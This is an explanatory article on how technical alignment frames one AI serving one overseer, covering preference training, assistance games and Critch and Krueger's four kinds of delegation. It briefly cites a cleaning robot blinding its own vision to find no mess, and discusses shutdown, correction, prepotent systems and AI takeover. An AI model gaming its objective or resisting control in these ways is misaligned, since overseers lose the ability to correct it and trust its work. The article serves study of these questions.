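# One AI and One Overseer: The Usual Framing of Technical Alignment and the Four Kinds of Delegation

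## The one-human, one-AI setup that alignment methods assume

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The field took its name in the mid-2010s, and developers later used one of its methods, training on human preferences, in ChatGPT and the language models that followed. Much of the field's technical work starts from the simple case of one AI system and one person or organisation whose wishes the system should serve.

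The picture of one human and one AI is older than the field of technical alignment. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of trouble wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other are coupled" to pursue a common purpose. His example was a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until the unsold bottles bankrupt its owner. Critch and Krueger (2020) quote the passage at length in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report on how AI research could lower the risk of human extinction.

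### Terms

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean one automated decision-making unit or any collection of them, whether or not the units cooperate. A chatbot is an AI system, and so is a group of competing trading programs. An agent, more narrowly, is a system that takes actions in an environment and responds to what happens next.

Economists use "agent" in another sense, paired with "principal". The principal, such as an employer, sets incentives so that the agent, an employee, works for the principal's profit. Alignment researchers have borrowed the pair, using "principal" for the person, organisation or AI system on whose behalf an AI system acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the analogy is limited, because an employee arrives with desires of their own. On its account, an AI system goes wrong only because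 the principal knows something about the goal that the system does not. If people could write the right goal down in full, they could program it in. Many researchers now think this account is too simple, because training may leave a system with goals that differ from the ones its developers specified. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) places this possibility at the centre of worries about AI takeover.

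Delegation means handing responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. Critch and Krueger chose the word so that their arguments would not depend on AI systems having a point of view, and so that humans would remain accountable for what they hand over.

Alignment has several definitions. In an essay that followed the 2020 report, Critch gives the usual one as getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a human person or institution wants. A system that tries has intent alignment, and one that succeeds has impact alignment. Suppose someone asks an AI system to move their savings to the safest bank, and the system searches for it but relies on an outdated list and picks a bank that is about to fail. The system has intent alignment but lacks impact alignment. Better information would prevent this failure, but it would not help if the system had never been looking for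 the safest bank.

What the human "wants" is also open to interpretation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can all differ. On any of these readings, Critch's definition involves one AI system and one person or institution, which is conveniently called one-to-one alignment.

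### Preference training: one reward function

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each moment t it receives an observation oₜ, takes an action aₜ and gets a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The method works well when someone can write the scoring rule, as in a video game, but poorly when nobody knows how to write one, as for scrambling an egg well.

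Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written rule with a learned one. Their setup contains "a human overseer" who can compare short stretches of behaviour, and it trains two neural networks. One is the policy, π, which chooses actions. The other is the reward estimate, r̂ ("r-hat"), which predicts what the human would approve of. Three processes run side by side:

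1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that r̂ predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to the human, who marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The program adjusts r̂ to fit all the verdicts collected so far.

The third process needs a rule that connects rewards to verdicts. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two clips, and σ¹ ≻ σ² for "the human preferred the first". The predicted probability of that verdict is

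P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) / [exp(Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) + exp(Σ r̂(o²ₜ, a²ₜ))]

where each sum adds up the predicted reward over the length of one clip. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and the Elo ratings of chess players work on the same principle. If the first clip totals 2 and the second totals 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the human prefers the first. If the totals are equal it gives 50 per cent. Training changes r̂ so as to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible.

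In this formula, the symbol ≻ and the label μ, which records each verdict in the database, represent the human. π represents the AI, and r̂ is a running estimate of what the human wants. There is one of each. In the experiments, hired contractors compared the clips, but each database entry holds only two clips and a verdict, without recording who gave it. The fitting procedure therefore treats all the verdicts as one person's, even where raters disagree. Christiano and colleagues did average several reward predictors, but they trained these on random resamples of the same data and used the variation in their predictions to decide which clips to show next.

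The method needed only fifteen minutes to five hours of human feedback for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks it was tested on. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which no one had a reward formula.

The same equation is still the standard one for language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose latest version dates from November 2026, presents the Bradley–Terry reward model as the canonical form. The two clips become two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each answer a single number. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the numbers, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change it. Preference training is now one of several stages. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions from examples, and they also train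 it on problems whose answers they can check, such as mathematics. That last kind of training replaces the human's verdict with a test of correctness, but in its basic form it still trains one model to maximize one score.

### The assistance game: one human and one robot

Preference training leaves the human with little to do except judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a model in which the human could also teach, and they started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. An obvious flaw is that a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning could learn to seek coffee for itself, when it should learn that the person wants coffee. A subtler flaw is that a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, teaches the robot poorly.

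Their answer was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now usually call the assistance game. Formally it is a game for two players, "a human or principal", H, and "a robot or agent", R. Its ingredients are:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
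- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ that captures what the human wants, with a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- P₀, the probability distribution that supplies the first state and the value of θ;
- γ, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, both the human and the robot know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human sees the actual value. At every step, both observe the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. Because they share this reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by revealing it.

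Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose the robot starts out treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the true value is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, which brings the total to 47.84. If the human makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this to mean that the human values the two almost equally, the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51. The human's own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth over 3 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy for a human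 acting alone can be the wrong one when a robot is learning from the human's actions.

The restriction to one human simplifies the mathematics. Games in which several players hold private information are, in general, extremely hard to solve. In the assistance game, θ is the only private information and both players want the same thing, so a best pair of strategies exists, and finding it reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker. This would no longer hold with a second human who had a different θ, because the players would not all share one reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that it would be interesting to consider a robot serving a group of people whose aims may compete, then continue with the two-player game.

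Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an instance of this framework in which the human can only state preferences. The two best-known formal accounts of learning what a human wants therefore have the same basic structure.

### The framing in the founding agendas

Research agendas from the same years describe a similar setup in words. Soares and Fallenstein wrote *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of advanced AI. MIRI announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* on 23 December 2014. They asked how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps "its programmers" to correct their mistakes. They called a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial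 goals "aligned", and Critch and Krueger credit them with introducing the concept.

Soares and Fallenstein saw that the principal might be more than one person. They wrote that an agent must learn the preferences of its operators, and added in a footnote that this could mean all humans, or all sapient creatures. They also warned that operators in full control of a superintelligent system would hold unprecedented power. They largely set these matters aside because they thought the technical problem needed solving whoever the principal turned out to be. Their discussion of decision theory includes a second AI, an exact copy of the agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against it, but they focus on how the one agent should choose.

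*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the subject closer to ordinary machine learning. It says an accident occurs when "a human designer" had a certain task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is a single office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. All five of the paper's research problems concern how one designer can get acceptable behaviour from one machine.

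Under the heading "Multi-Agent Approaches", Amodei and colleagues consider more than two parties. They write that side effects are a problem because they harm others, so a robot should ideally understand all the agents around it, including humans, and avoid damaging their interests. But the first technique they suggest, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, again has only two players.

### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

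Recent documents cover more topics but keep much of this wording. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes misalignment as an AI system taking actions that it knows its developer did not intend. The paper uses a separate category, "structural risks", for harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems with no single one at fault, and it leaves these risks out of its scope.

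*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, gives a common definition of alignment as the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviours "consistent with those intended by its human creators or operators". The definition refers to a single AI and assumes that its several creators intend the same thing. Casper and colleagues recommend assistance games for learning one user's goals, but their research programme also covers disagreement among stakeholders, as a separate problem, and the stability of multi-agent systems, in a companion report on AI agents.

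Technical definitions of alignment commonly assume one system and one overseer, but other definitions do not. Jha and colleagues treat alignment as a relation between two things and ask what researchers put on each side. When the aim is reliable performance of tasks, they find that researchers align AI behaviour with the developer's intentions, which is the usual pair. When the aim is to avoid harm to society, they find that the thing to align is an AI system together with the social setting of its use, and the standard comes from outside the developer. In this sense, a recommender system that does exactly what its owner wants can count as misaligned.

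Critch and Krueger had looked for the same pattern in five earlier research agendas, including the two described above. They judged that four of the five did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders. The exception, a 2015 set of research priorities by Stuart Russell and others, had a section on law and ethics that they thought could count. They compared the agendas only on the number of humans, not on whether they dealt with several AI systems at once. Their general claim, from June 2020, was that "much of the technical research" that people cite, formally or informally, as relevant to catastrophic risks from AI had focused "primarily on single/single delegation". They used this term for one human stakeholder delegating to one AI system.

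## The four kinds of delegation

Single/single delegation is one of four kinds that Critch and Krueger distinguish by counting the humans and the AI systems involved. The number of humans always comes first in the name, and as a reminder they add that humans come before AI "in history, and in importance". The four kinds are:

- single/single: one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system;
- single/multi: one human stakeholder delegates to several AI systems;
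- multi/single: several human stakeholders delegate to one AI system;
- multi/multi: several human stakeholders delegate to several AI systems.

When a traveller asks one booking assistant to arrange a week in Lisbon, the delegation is single/single. The assistant has to work out what she wants, such as whether she would take a night flight to save money. If she instead uses three agents, one for flights, one for hotels and one to keep the budget, the delegation is single/multi. The trip can still go wrong even if each agent does its own job well, for example, if the flight agent books a cheap flight that lands a day before the hotel booking starts.

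If her whole family shares one assistant, the delegation is multi/single. The assistant has no other machines to coordinate with, but her son wants the beach and her mother wants museums, and it can't give both of them the whole week. Multi/multi delegation arises when many travellers send their own agents to the same airline before a holiday weekend. The agents compete for the same seats, so what each one can get depends on what the others do.

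These definitions depend on the number of parties, not on whether they cooperate. The AI systems may compete with each other, and the people who made them may too. Multi/multi delegation also doesn't require one AI system per person. It includes ten travellers with three agents each, as well as ten travellers who share two agents.

### When an institution counts as one stakeholder

A single human stakeholder can be a person or an institution. An institution qualifies if it is "sufficiently internally aligned and organized" for an AI system to model it as a single human. A company with a fixed travel policy and one manager who approves every booking would probably qualify, but a company whose sales and finance departments send the booking system contradictory orders probably would not. Critch and Krueger say that when and how to treat an institution as one stakeholder is an open research question.

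So the same people can move from one kind of delegation to another. A family that has agreed on the beach and wants only a cheap flight there is close to a single stakeholder. If they start arguing about museums again after the assistant has begun booking, they become several stakeholders.

Choosing a spokesperson doesn't always solve this. Critch and Krueger consider a committee that elects one delegate to pass its wishes to an AI system. The system may still need to model the committee, including which members have more authority, to work out what the delegate means.

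### When AI systems count as several

Counting AI systems is harder, because one "AI system" can itself be a collection of units. Critch and Krueger count units as several systems if they are operationally separate. Such units run on physically or virtually separate computing resources. Each unit also has relatively high-bandwidth connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators (the parts it uses to act on the world), but only relatively low-bandwidth connections to the other units. Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection can carry in a given time.

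"Virtually separate" means that the units can share a building or even a computer. The traveller's three agents might run in one data centre. The flight agent compares thousands of fares internally and sends the budget agent only a price and a date, so the two count as separate systems. A program that searched fares and hotels together, with all the information in one place, would count as one system even if it showed the traveller three differently named helpers. Copies of the same program can also count as several systems. Critch and Krueger discuss, under single/multi delegation, how an AI system should reason when other copies of it are running. The test is rough because they give no figure for how limited the communication between units must be.

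They considered treating the whole collection as one agent and asking only whether that agent serves the human, but decided this would hide the problems of how to divide the work and how much freedom to give each unit when the group also has to function. They accept that it sometimes helps to view the same machines both as one agent and as many. They also expect the units to remain separate for physical reasons. Individual processors are running into speed limits, so engineers use more of them in parallel, and only a limited amount of information can pass between them.

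Critch and Krueger recommend modelling separate units that serve a common purpose as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The model has n units and a state of the world, s. At each step, unit i receives its own observation, oᵢ, and chooses an action, aᵢ, using only the observations it has received so far. The next state and the reward both depend on the current state and the combined actions of all the units. The reward, R(s, a₁, …, aₙ), is a single number that all the units share.

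If a central processor could see every observation and choose every action, this would be an ordinary problem with a single decision-maker. It is harder because the agents are separate. The flight agent has to choose without knowing what the hotel agent has found, unless the hotel agent sends it a message. The shared reward suits single/multi delegation, where all the units serve one stakeholder, but not the travellers who compete for seats, because a seat for one can be a loss for another.

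### Why "delegation" and not "alignment"

Critch and Krueger organised their report around delegation partly because they wanted a word that kept responsibility with humans. They also thought the meaning of "alignment" was at least somewhat clear for one AI system and one stakeholder, but much less clear for larger numbers. If several stakeholders want different things, it is hard to say what a system aligned with all of them would do. With several AI systems, "alignment" could mean that each system is aligned with its own stakeholder or stakeholders, or that the systems are aligned as a group.

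A case can fit one of these two meanings and not the other. Suppose 300 people want to fly to Lisbon on a Friday, and three flights have 100 seats each. The airline lets customers hold a seat for free until shortly before departure. None of the travellers has decided on a time, so each one's agent tries to hold a seat on every flight. The first 100 agents take all 300 seats, and the other 200 travellers find the flights full and stay at home. Just before each departure, the first 100 travellers release the seats they don't need. The three planes leave with 100 passengers and 200 empty seats between them.

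Each agent was doing what its user wanted, yet together the agents left most of the travellers at home and the planes empty. A rule limiting each person to one held seat would have let everyone fly. But an agent that followed this rule while the others ignored it would have served its own user worse. Saying that the agents should be "aligned" doesn't settle whether they should follow the rule.

Critch and Krueger avoid part of this difficulty by defining misalignment instead. People with different values may never agree on the best outcome, but nearly all of them would agree that some outcomes are worse than the present. Critch and Krueger use human extinction as the threshold because it is the subject of their report. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change.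 They call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment.

This definition works for any number of stakeholders and AI systems, because it depends only on what happens to humanity. It also sets a low standard, since a prepotent system that left people alive but miserable would not count as misaligned. Critch and Krueger say that other purposes might call for a different threshold.

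### The grid of research directions

Critch and Krueger also divide each kind of delegation by three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to tell the system what to do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed.

The traveller comprehends her booking assistant if she knows that it ranks flights by price and ignores the time between connections. She instructs it by giving it her dates and budget. She has control if she can block its access to her bank card when it starts buying the wrong tickets. Critch and Krueger treat control separately from instruction, even though shutting down a machine could be called an instruction, because the purpose of a shutdown is to override every other instruction.

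Critch and Krueger arrange their 29 research directions, or lines of technical work, in a grid of twelve cells, one for each combination of the four kinds of delegation and three abilities. The table gives the number of directions in each cell and a brief description of them.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5: explaining an AI system's decisions; confidence levels that match success rates; mathematical proofs about software; AI help with human deliberation; models of reasoning with limited computing power | 3: learning people's preferences; inferring their beliefs; modelling how they think | 4: safe shutdown and handover; acceptance of correction; deference to humans; how parties behave when they can inspect each other's reasoning | 12 |
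| Single/multi | 4: theories of coordination; readable messages between machines; detecting cooperation and conflict among AI systems; readable reports up a chain of command | 4: human oversight at each level of a hierarchy; purposes that carry over to AI-built systems; learning ethics compatible with humans; reasoning as one of many copies | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1: private discussion for an overseeing committee | 3: modelling how committees decide; settling disagreements about facts; finding plans that everyone accepts | 1: shared control over a running system | 5 |
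| Multi/multi | 1: criteria for outside oversight of developers | 1: learning to respect a society's implicit agreements | 2: protection against unsafe modification; stable roles for humans among AI systems | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

The totals fall from twelve to four partly because Critch and Krueger list each research direction only in the earliest cell where it would be useful. They expect discoveries about single/single delegation to help with the single/multi and multi/single kinds, and discoveries about those to help with multi/multi. Within each kind, they expect work on comprehension to help with instruction, and work on both to help with control. Learning people's preferences therefore appears under single/single delegation, although it matters just as much for an assistant shared by a family.

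Multi/single comprehension has only one entry because a method that helps one user understand an AI system can usually help many users. Private discussion is an exception, since it matters only when several overseers need to talk without the system learning what they say. Critch and Krueger say that multi/multi instruction raises many new challenges and that their one entry for it is only an illustration.

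Single/multi control is the only empty cell, for lack of proposals. Critch and Krueger say that shutdown, correction and deference all have counterparts when one person relies on several AI systems. They describe ways these could fail but name no research that could begin to fix them, leaving that to the reader and future researchers. One possible failure is a stop command that reaches only some of the systems. If the traveller's budget agent stops but her flight agent keeps buying, she could be worse off than if she had left both running.

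The numbers describe one report and are a poor guide to the whole field. Critch and Krueger deliberately chose directions from different areas of AI research, without counting publications or researchers. They call the collection incomplete and don't rank its entries, which differ greatly in size. Preference learning, already an active field with commercial uses in 2020, counts as one direction, and so do general methods for shutting down an AI system or handing over its tasks, on which they found little technical work. On his web page *ARCHES*, Critch writes that the report is "very far from an authoritative or final statement."

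### Research with no human in the problem

In November 2020, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* applied the same scheme to ten areas in which researchers were already publishing. Critch classified each area by the simplest arrangement of humans and AI systems it applies to. The basic problems of some areas can be stated without mentioning humans, so he added two categories, zero/single and zero/multi, to the original four.

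Critch put two areas under zero/single. One is robustness to changing conditions, the study of whether a system still works when the world differs from its training data. A flight-search program trained on last year's timetables has this problem no matter who uses it. The other is agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they make decisions. Under zero/multi he put multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn while interacting with one another. Two booking agents could train this way in a simulated market with no real passengers.

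Four of the other areas were classified as single/single: preference learning, avoiding side effects, human-robot interaction, and interpretability, which aims to make an AI system's reasoning understandable to people. Two were classified as multi/single: fairness in machine learning, and computational social choice, which uses algorithms to model and make group decisions. Accountability in machine learning was the only multi/multi area, and no area was classified as single/multi.

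The essay and the earlier report sometimes classify the same kind of research differently. The report puts models of reasoning with limited computing power under single/single delegation, because people need to know what an AI system can and cannot work out. The essay treats these models as part of agent foundations, which it puts under zero/single. The report's discussion of single/multi delegation cites an experiment in which two programs learned a cooperative version of the video game Pong, where both lose points if either misses the ball. The essay puts such multi-agent learning under zero/multi.

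The placements differ because the report sorts research by the kind of delegation it could improve, while the essay sorts it by the simplest setting where the problem arises. The two Pong programs can learn to play together without a human stakeholder. A person becomes part of the problem once the programs work for someone, such as by finding a flight and a hotel for the same week.

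## Why one-to-one success leads to many people and many AIs

Critch and Krueger doubt that a powerful AI system would serve a single stakeholder for long. Once people know how to delegate effectively to one such system, others will want to share control of it, and its creators and their rivals will want to make more systems like it. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. It is a claim about incentives, which they say "will likely exist" for both changes soon after such delegation becomes possible.

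### Four pathways

Suppose a small company builds an AI system that designs medicines far better than any human laboratory. The founders agree on what it is for, so the delegation is single/single. Critch and Krueger describe four ways in which such an arrangement could change:

- Outsiders seek a share of control. A government or a large investor sees how much the system can do and wants to own it or help direct it.
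- The creators fall out. They may never have discussed how to use the system, perhaps because they doubted it would work. Now one founder wants to cure rare diseases and another wants to sell to the highest bidder.
- The creators sell copies. Every hospital and drug company is a possible customer.
- Rivals replicate the system. Other research groups see that it works and have both scientific and commercial reasons to build their own.

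Outside pressure and quarrels among the creators add humans but no AI systems, so they lead to multi/single delegation. Sales and replication add AI systems, and also humans, because each buyer or rival has its own aims. They therefore lead to multi/multi delegation. No pathway on the list leads to single/multi delegation, which arises if the company keeps every copy and runs them as its own team.

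In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch explained why he expected quarrels and outside pressure. He said that only big teams that work well together are likely to win a race to build very powerful AI, and that a big team will probably include people who object to using it to take over the world. Outsiders would object too, because people tend to fear and oppose anyone with far more power than they have. So he expected AI companies to provide particular services instead of trying to take over the world.

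In Critch's example, OpenAI summarises the thousands of emails that Microsoft's customers send in a day, and Microsoft's developers use the summaries to decide what to work on next. If the summaries are wrong, Microsoft complains to OpenAI. The customers are responsible for what they ask, Microsoft for what it provides and OpenAI for the summaries, but nobody is responsible for the whole. He allowed for one exception, in which someone with enough weapons takes all the power by force.

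One objection to the thesis is that the first powerful system could prevent anyone from building a second. Critch accepted the logic but called acting on it politically crazy, because a group that plans to take over the world in order to save it will alienate the people it needs to work with. He added that if ten laboratories pursued such a plan, one might wrongly believe it had found a safe way to carry it out. These are reasons not to try, but they don't settle whether a leading developer could succeed, which depends partly on how long its lead lasts.

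### Research benefits and deployment benefits

If the thesis is right, progress on one-to-one alignment can help and harm at the same time. Critch and Krueger separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment (releasing a system into real use). Single/single research should help later work on the other kinds of delegation, but deploying a system before that work is done can do harm.

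In the harmful case they describe, researchers make a breakthrough in single/single delegation while multi/multi delegation is still poorly understood. Companies then release several AI systems, each built to serve a different stakeholder. The systems immediately begin to affect one another, but their designers had planned only for each system and its own user. The resulting errors are dangerous if the systems are powerful enough in combination. Society usually learns from premature releases and corrects them, but it could not learn from one that caused human extinction.

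In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch compared single/single delegation to a building material. Someone who plans to build a house of clay should study clay, so it is reasonable to start with one human and one AI. But a company can't sell a powerful system that nobody can get to do what they want, so solving one-to-one alignment also allows the company to release the system. Alignment researchers had long warned that AI would become capable before anyone knew how to align it. Critch worried that one-to-one alignment would likewise arrive before anyone knew how to manage many people and many AIs.

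The history of preference training fits this account in part, since the method helped to turn language models into products that companies could sell.

Critch and Krueger add that reliable single/single methods could make competing developers more willing to release systems that are close to prepotent. The methods could also create false confidence. For example, switching off a faulty machine works well when the machine is simple, but may be politically impossible once it runs a country's food distribution.

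How much harm this does depends on how developers decide when to release a system. If they release it once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, better alignment methods mostly lead to an earlier release. If they weigh reliability against speed and cost, some of the improvement makes the product safer. An earlier release also does less harm if nobody would have used the extra time to study many-party cases. Critch and Krueger call single/single research the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent systems into society. They ask for multi/multi research to keep pace with it, not for single/single research to stop.

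### Three views of what to do in advance

Critch and Krueger describe three views on whether researchers need to prepare for many-party delegation before powerful systems exist. All three are compatible with the number of such systems growing.

On the optimistic view, people who have good single/single systems will manage the rest through treaties, laws and agreements, without new technical work. Two examples support this view. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy, maintains the internet's shared protocols by what its members call "rough consensus and running code".

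On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate without technical preparation. The main example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. Critch and Krueger attribute it to the trading algorithms of competing firms, and expect worse surprises if AI lets algorithms interact in many more areas of life. They also cite the First World War, in which generals used outdated tactics against machine guns and mustard gas.

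If half of all people could think a thousand times faster ten years from now than they do today, science and diplomacy might speed up enormously. But if the industries that gained most were polluting ones, they could wreck the environment before anyone reacted, and some people might use their new advantage to seize power. Critch and Krueger think a sudden spread of powerful single/single systems could destabilise society in a similar way.

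These analogies are inconclusive. Fourteen years was fast for a treaty but would be slow for a technology that rivals can copy in months. Internet standards are also a favourable case, since nearly everyone gains when computers can exchange data. But markets recovered from the flash crash, which is some evidence that people can repair this kind of failure afterwards.

Critch and Krueger take a precautionary view, which they present as a value judgement rather than a prediction. They think it is wise to work out the technical challenges of multi/multi delegation, and possible solutions, before the world becomes unstable enough to need them. They write that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Their view requires only that the pessimists might be right, and it leaves open how much effort researchers should move away from one-to-one alignment.

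### The million-operations calculation

Large numbers make safety harder even if the systems never interact. In the 2020 essay on research areas, Critch imagined that people carry out some AI-related operation a million times, a modest number for the world's population. Take the operation to be handing a task to an AI system, and suppose that a single failure could cause a catastrophe. If each operation is safe with probability p, and the failures are independent of one another, the chance that all of them are safe is p multiplied by itself a million times. To be 55 per cent sure that nothing goes wrong, we need

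p^1,000,000 = 0.55

p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

So each operation must be about 99.99994 per cent safe, which allows one failure in roughly 1.7 million. At one failure in a million, the chance that all the operations are safe falls from 55 to 37 per cent. Critch says that the 99.99994 per cent must hold "on average (on a log scale)", so some operations can be riskier if others are safer, as long as all the probabilities still multiply to 0.55.

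Independence means that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. This is a poor assumption for copies of one model, because they share the same flaws. The table keeps the overall chance of safety at 55 per cent and changes only how the failures are related.

| How failures are related | Safety each operation needs | Failures if anything goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 99.99994% | usually one |
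| Ten models with 100,000 operations each; a flaw makes all of one model's operations fail | 94.2% | at least 100,000 |
| All operations fail together or not at all | 55% | 1,000,000 |

If one failure is enough to end humanity, shared flaws make the target easier to reach because they leave fewer separate chances of failure. But shared flaws increase the danger if society could survive one failure but not 100,000 at once. The failures of real copies are probably partly correlated, since the copies have the same weaknesses but meet different users and situations.

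Critch applies similar reasoning to harms that add up, such as pollution. To keep the total from a million operations below 100 units, he writes, each may contribute at most 0.00001 units on average. Dividing 100 by a million gives 0.0001, so his limit is ten times stricter than necessary. The required average is the same whether or not the harms are correlated.

He also asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times after it has been safe a thousand times under controlled conditions. A thousand successes in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The independent case requires a rate about 5,000 times lower, and conditions outside the laboratory keep changing.

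The calculation is at least as strong an argument for making single systems extremely reliable as it is for research on many-party delegation. It includes the number of copies but not the effects of their interactions.

### How quickly rivals have matched leading models

The record to late 2026 clearly supports the replication pathway. Within about nine weeks, four companies released roughly equal models, as measured by an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of ability. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9). Google followed two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), and Meta in April with Muse Spark (155.1). These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each score.

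Open-weight models take longer to catch up. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It still led the open-weight models 29 days later, on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

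Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, or eight points on its index, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking and other cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

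The measured lag between closed and open models also depends on which model you start from. Raschka starts from the open model and looks back. Starting from a leading closed model and counting the time until an open one matches it can give a longer lag. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that no open model matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months later.

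Despite this fast copying, the leaders have stayed ahead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle". The newsletter Interconnects likewise describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

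These measurements cover only released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, so a leader's advantage could be larger than it appears. Models with equal scores may also behave differently. The record makes a lasting monopoly look unlikely at the present pace, but a few months' lead could still be decisive if one developer's models suddenly began improving much faster.

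### How many organisations run the same model

AI companies now routinely sell access to their systems. OpenAI has announced one million business customers, and OpenAI (2025) reported more than seven million individual ChatGPT accounts that employers pay for. Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, according to the news site DIGIT.

Many of these customers use several developers' systems. Okta, which manages employees' logins, found that by June 2026 most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform. Enterprise DNA (2026) reported that in August 2026, among businesses whose spending is tracked by the payments company Ramp, 43.5 per cent paid for Anthropic's products and 39.7 per cent paid for OpenAI's. Sales and replication have therefore together brought several similar systems to a very large number of stakeholders.

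The number of customers is only a rough guide to the number of AI systems. One customer may run thousands of sessions at once, and these count as separate systems if they exchange little information. But the developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone, so in that respect its customers are more like many people sharing one system.

Open-weight models have no such central switch. Epoch AI's data include versions of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 hosted by Fireworks, a company that did not create them. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, whatever the developer later decides.

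### Struggles over control

There is less evidence for the two pathways that add only humans. Outsiders do try to influence developers. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban affecting open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. But a rule about which models a company may release gives the government much less control than a share in directing a particular system would.

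Creators of AI systems have also fallen out with one another. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and reinstated him within days. That dispute was over who should run the company. Critch and Krueger had in mind a more specific case, in which a group splits over how to use a system that has turned out more powerful than its members expected.

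Widespread sales may be one reason such struggles have been limited. A government or company has less reason to fight for control of a leading model if it can buy access to it or download one nearly as good. If a developer kept a much stronger system to itself, outsiders would have more reason to demand a share.

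## Reasons given for studying one AI system at a time

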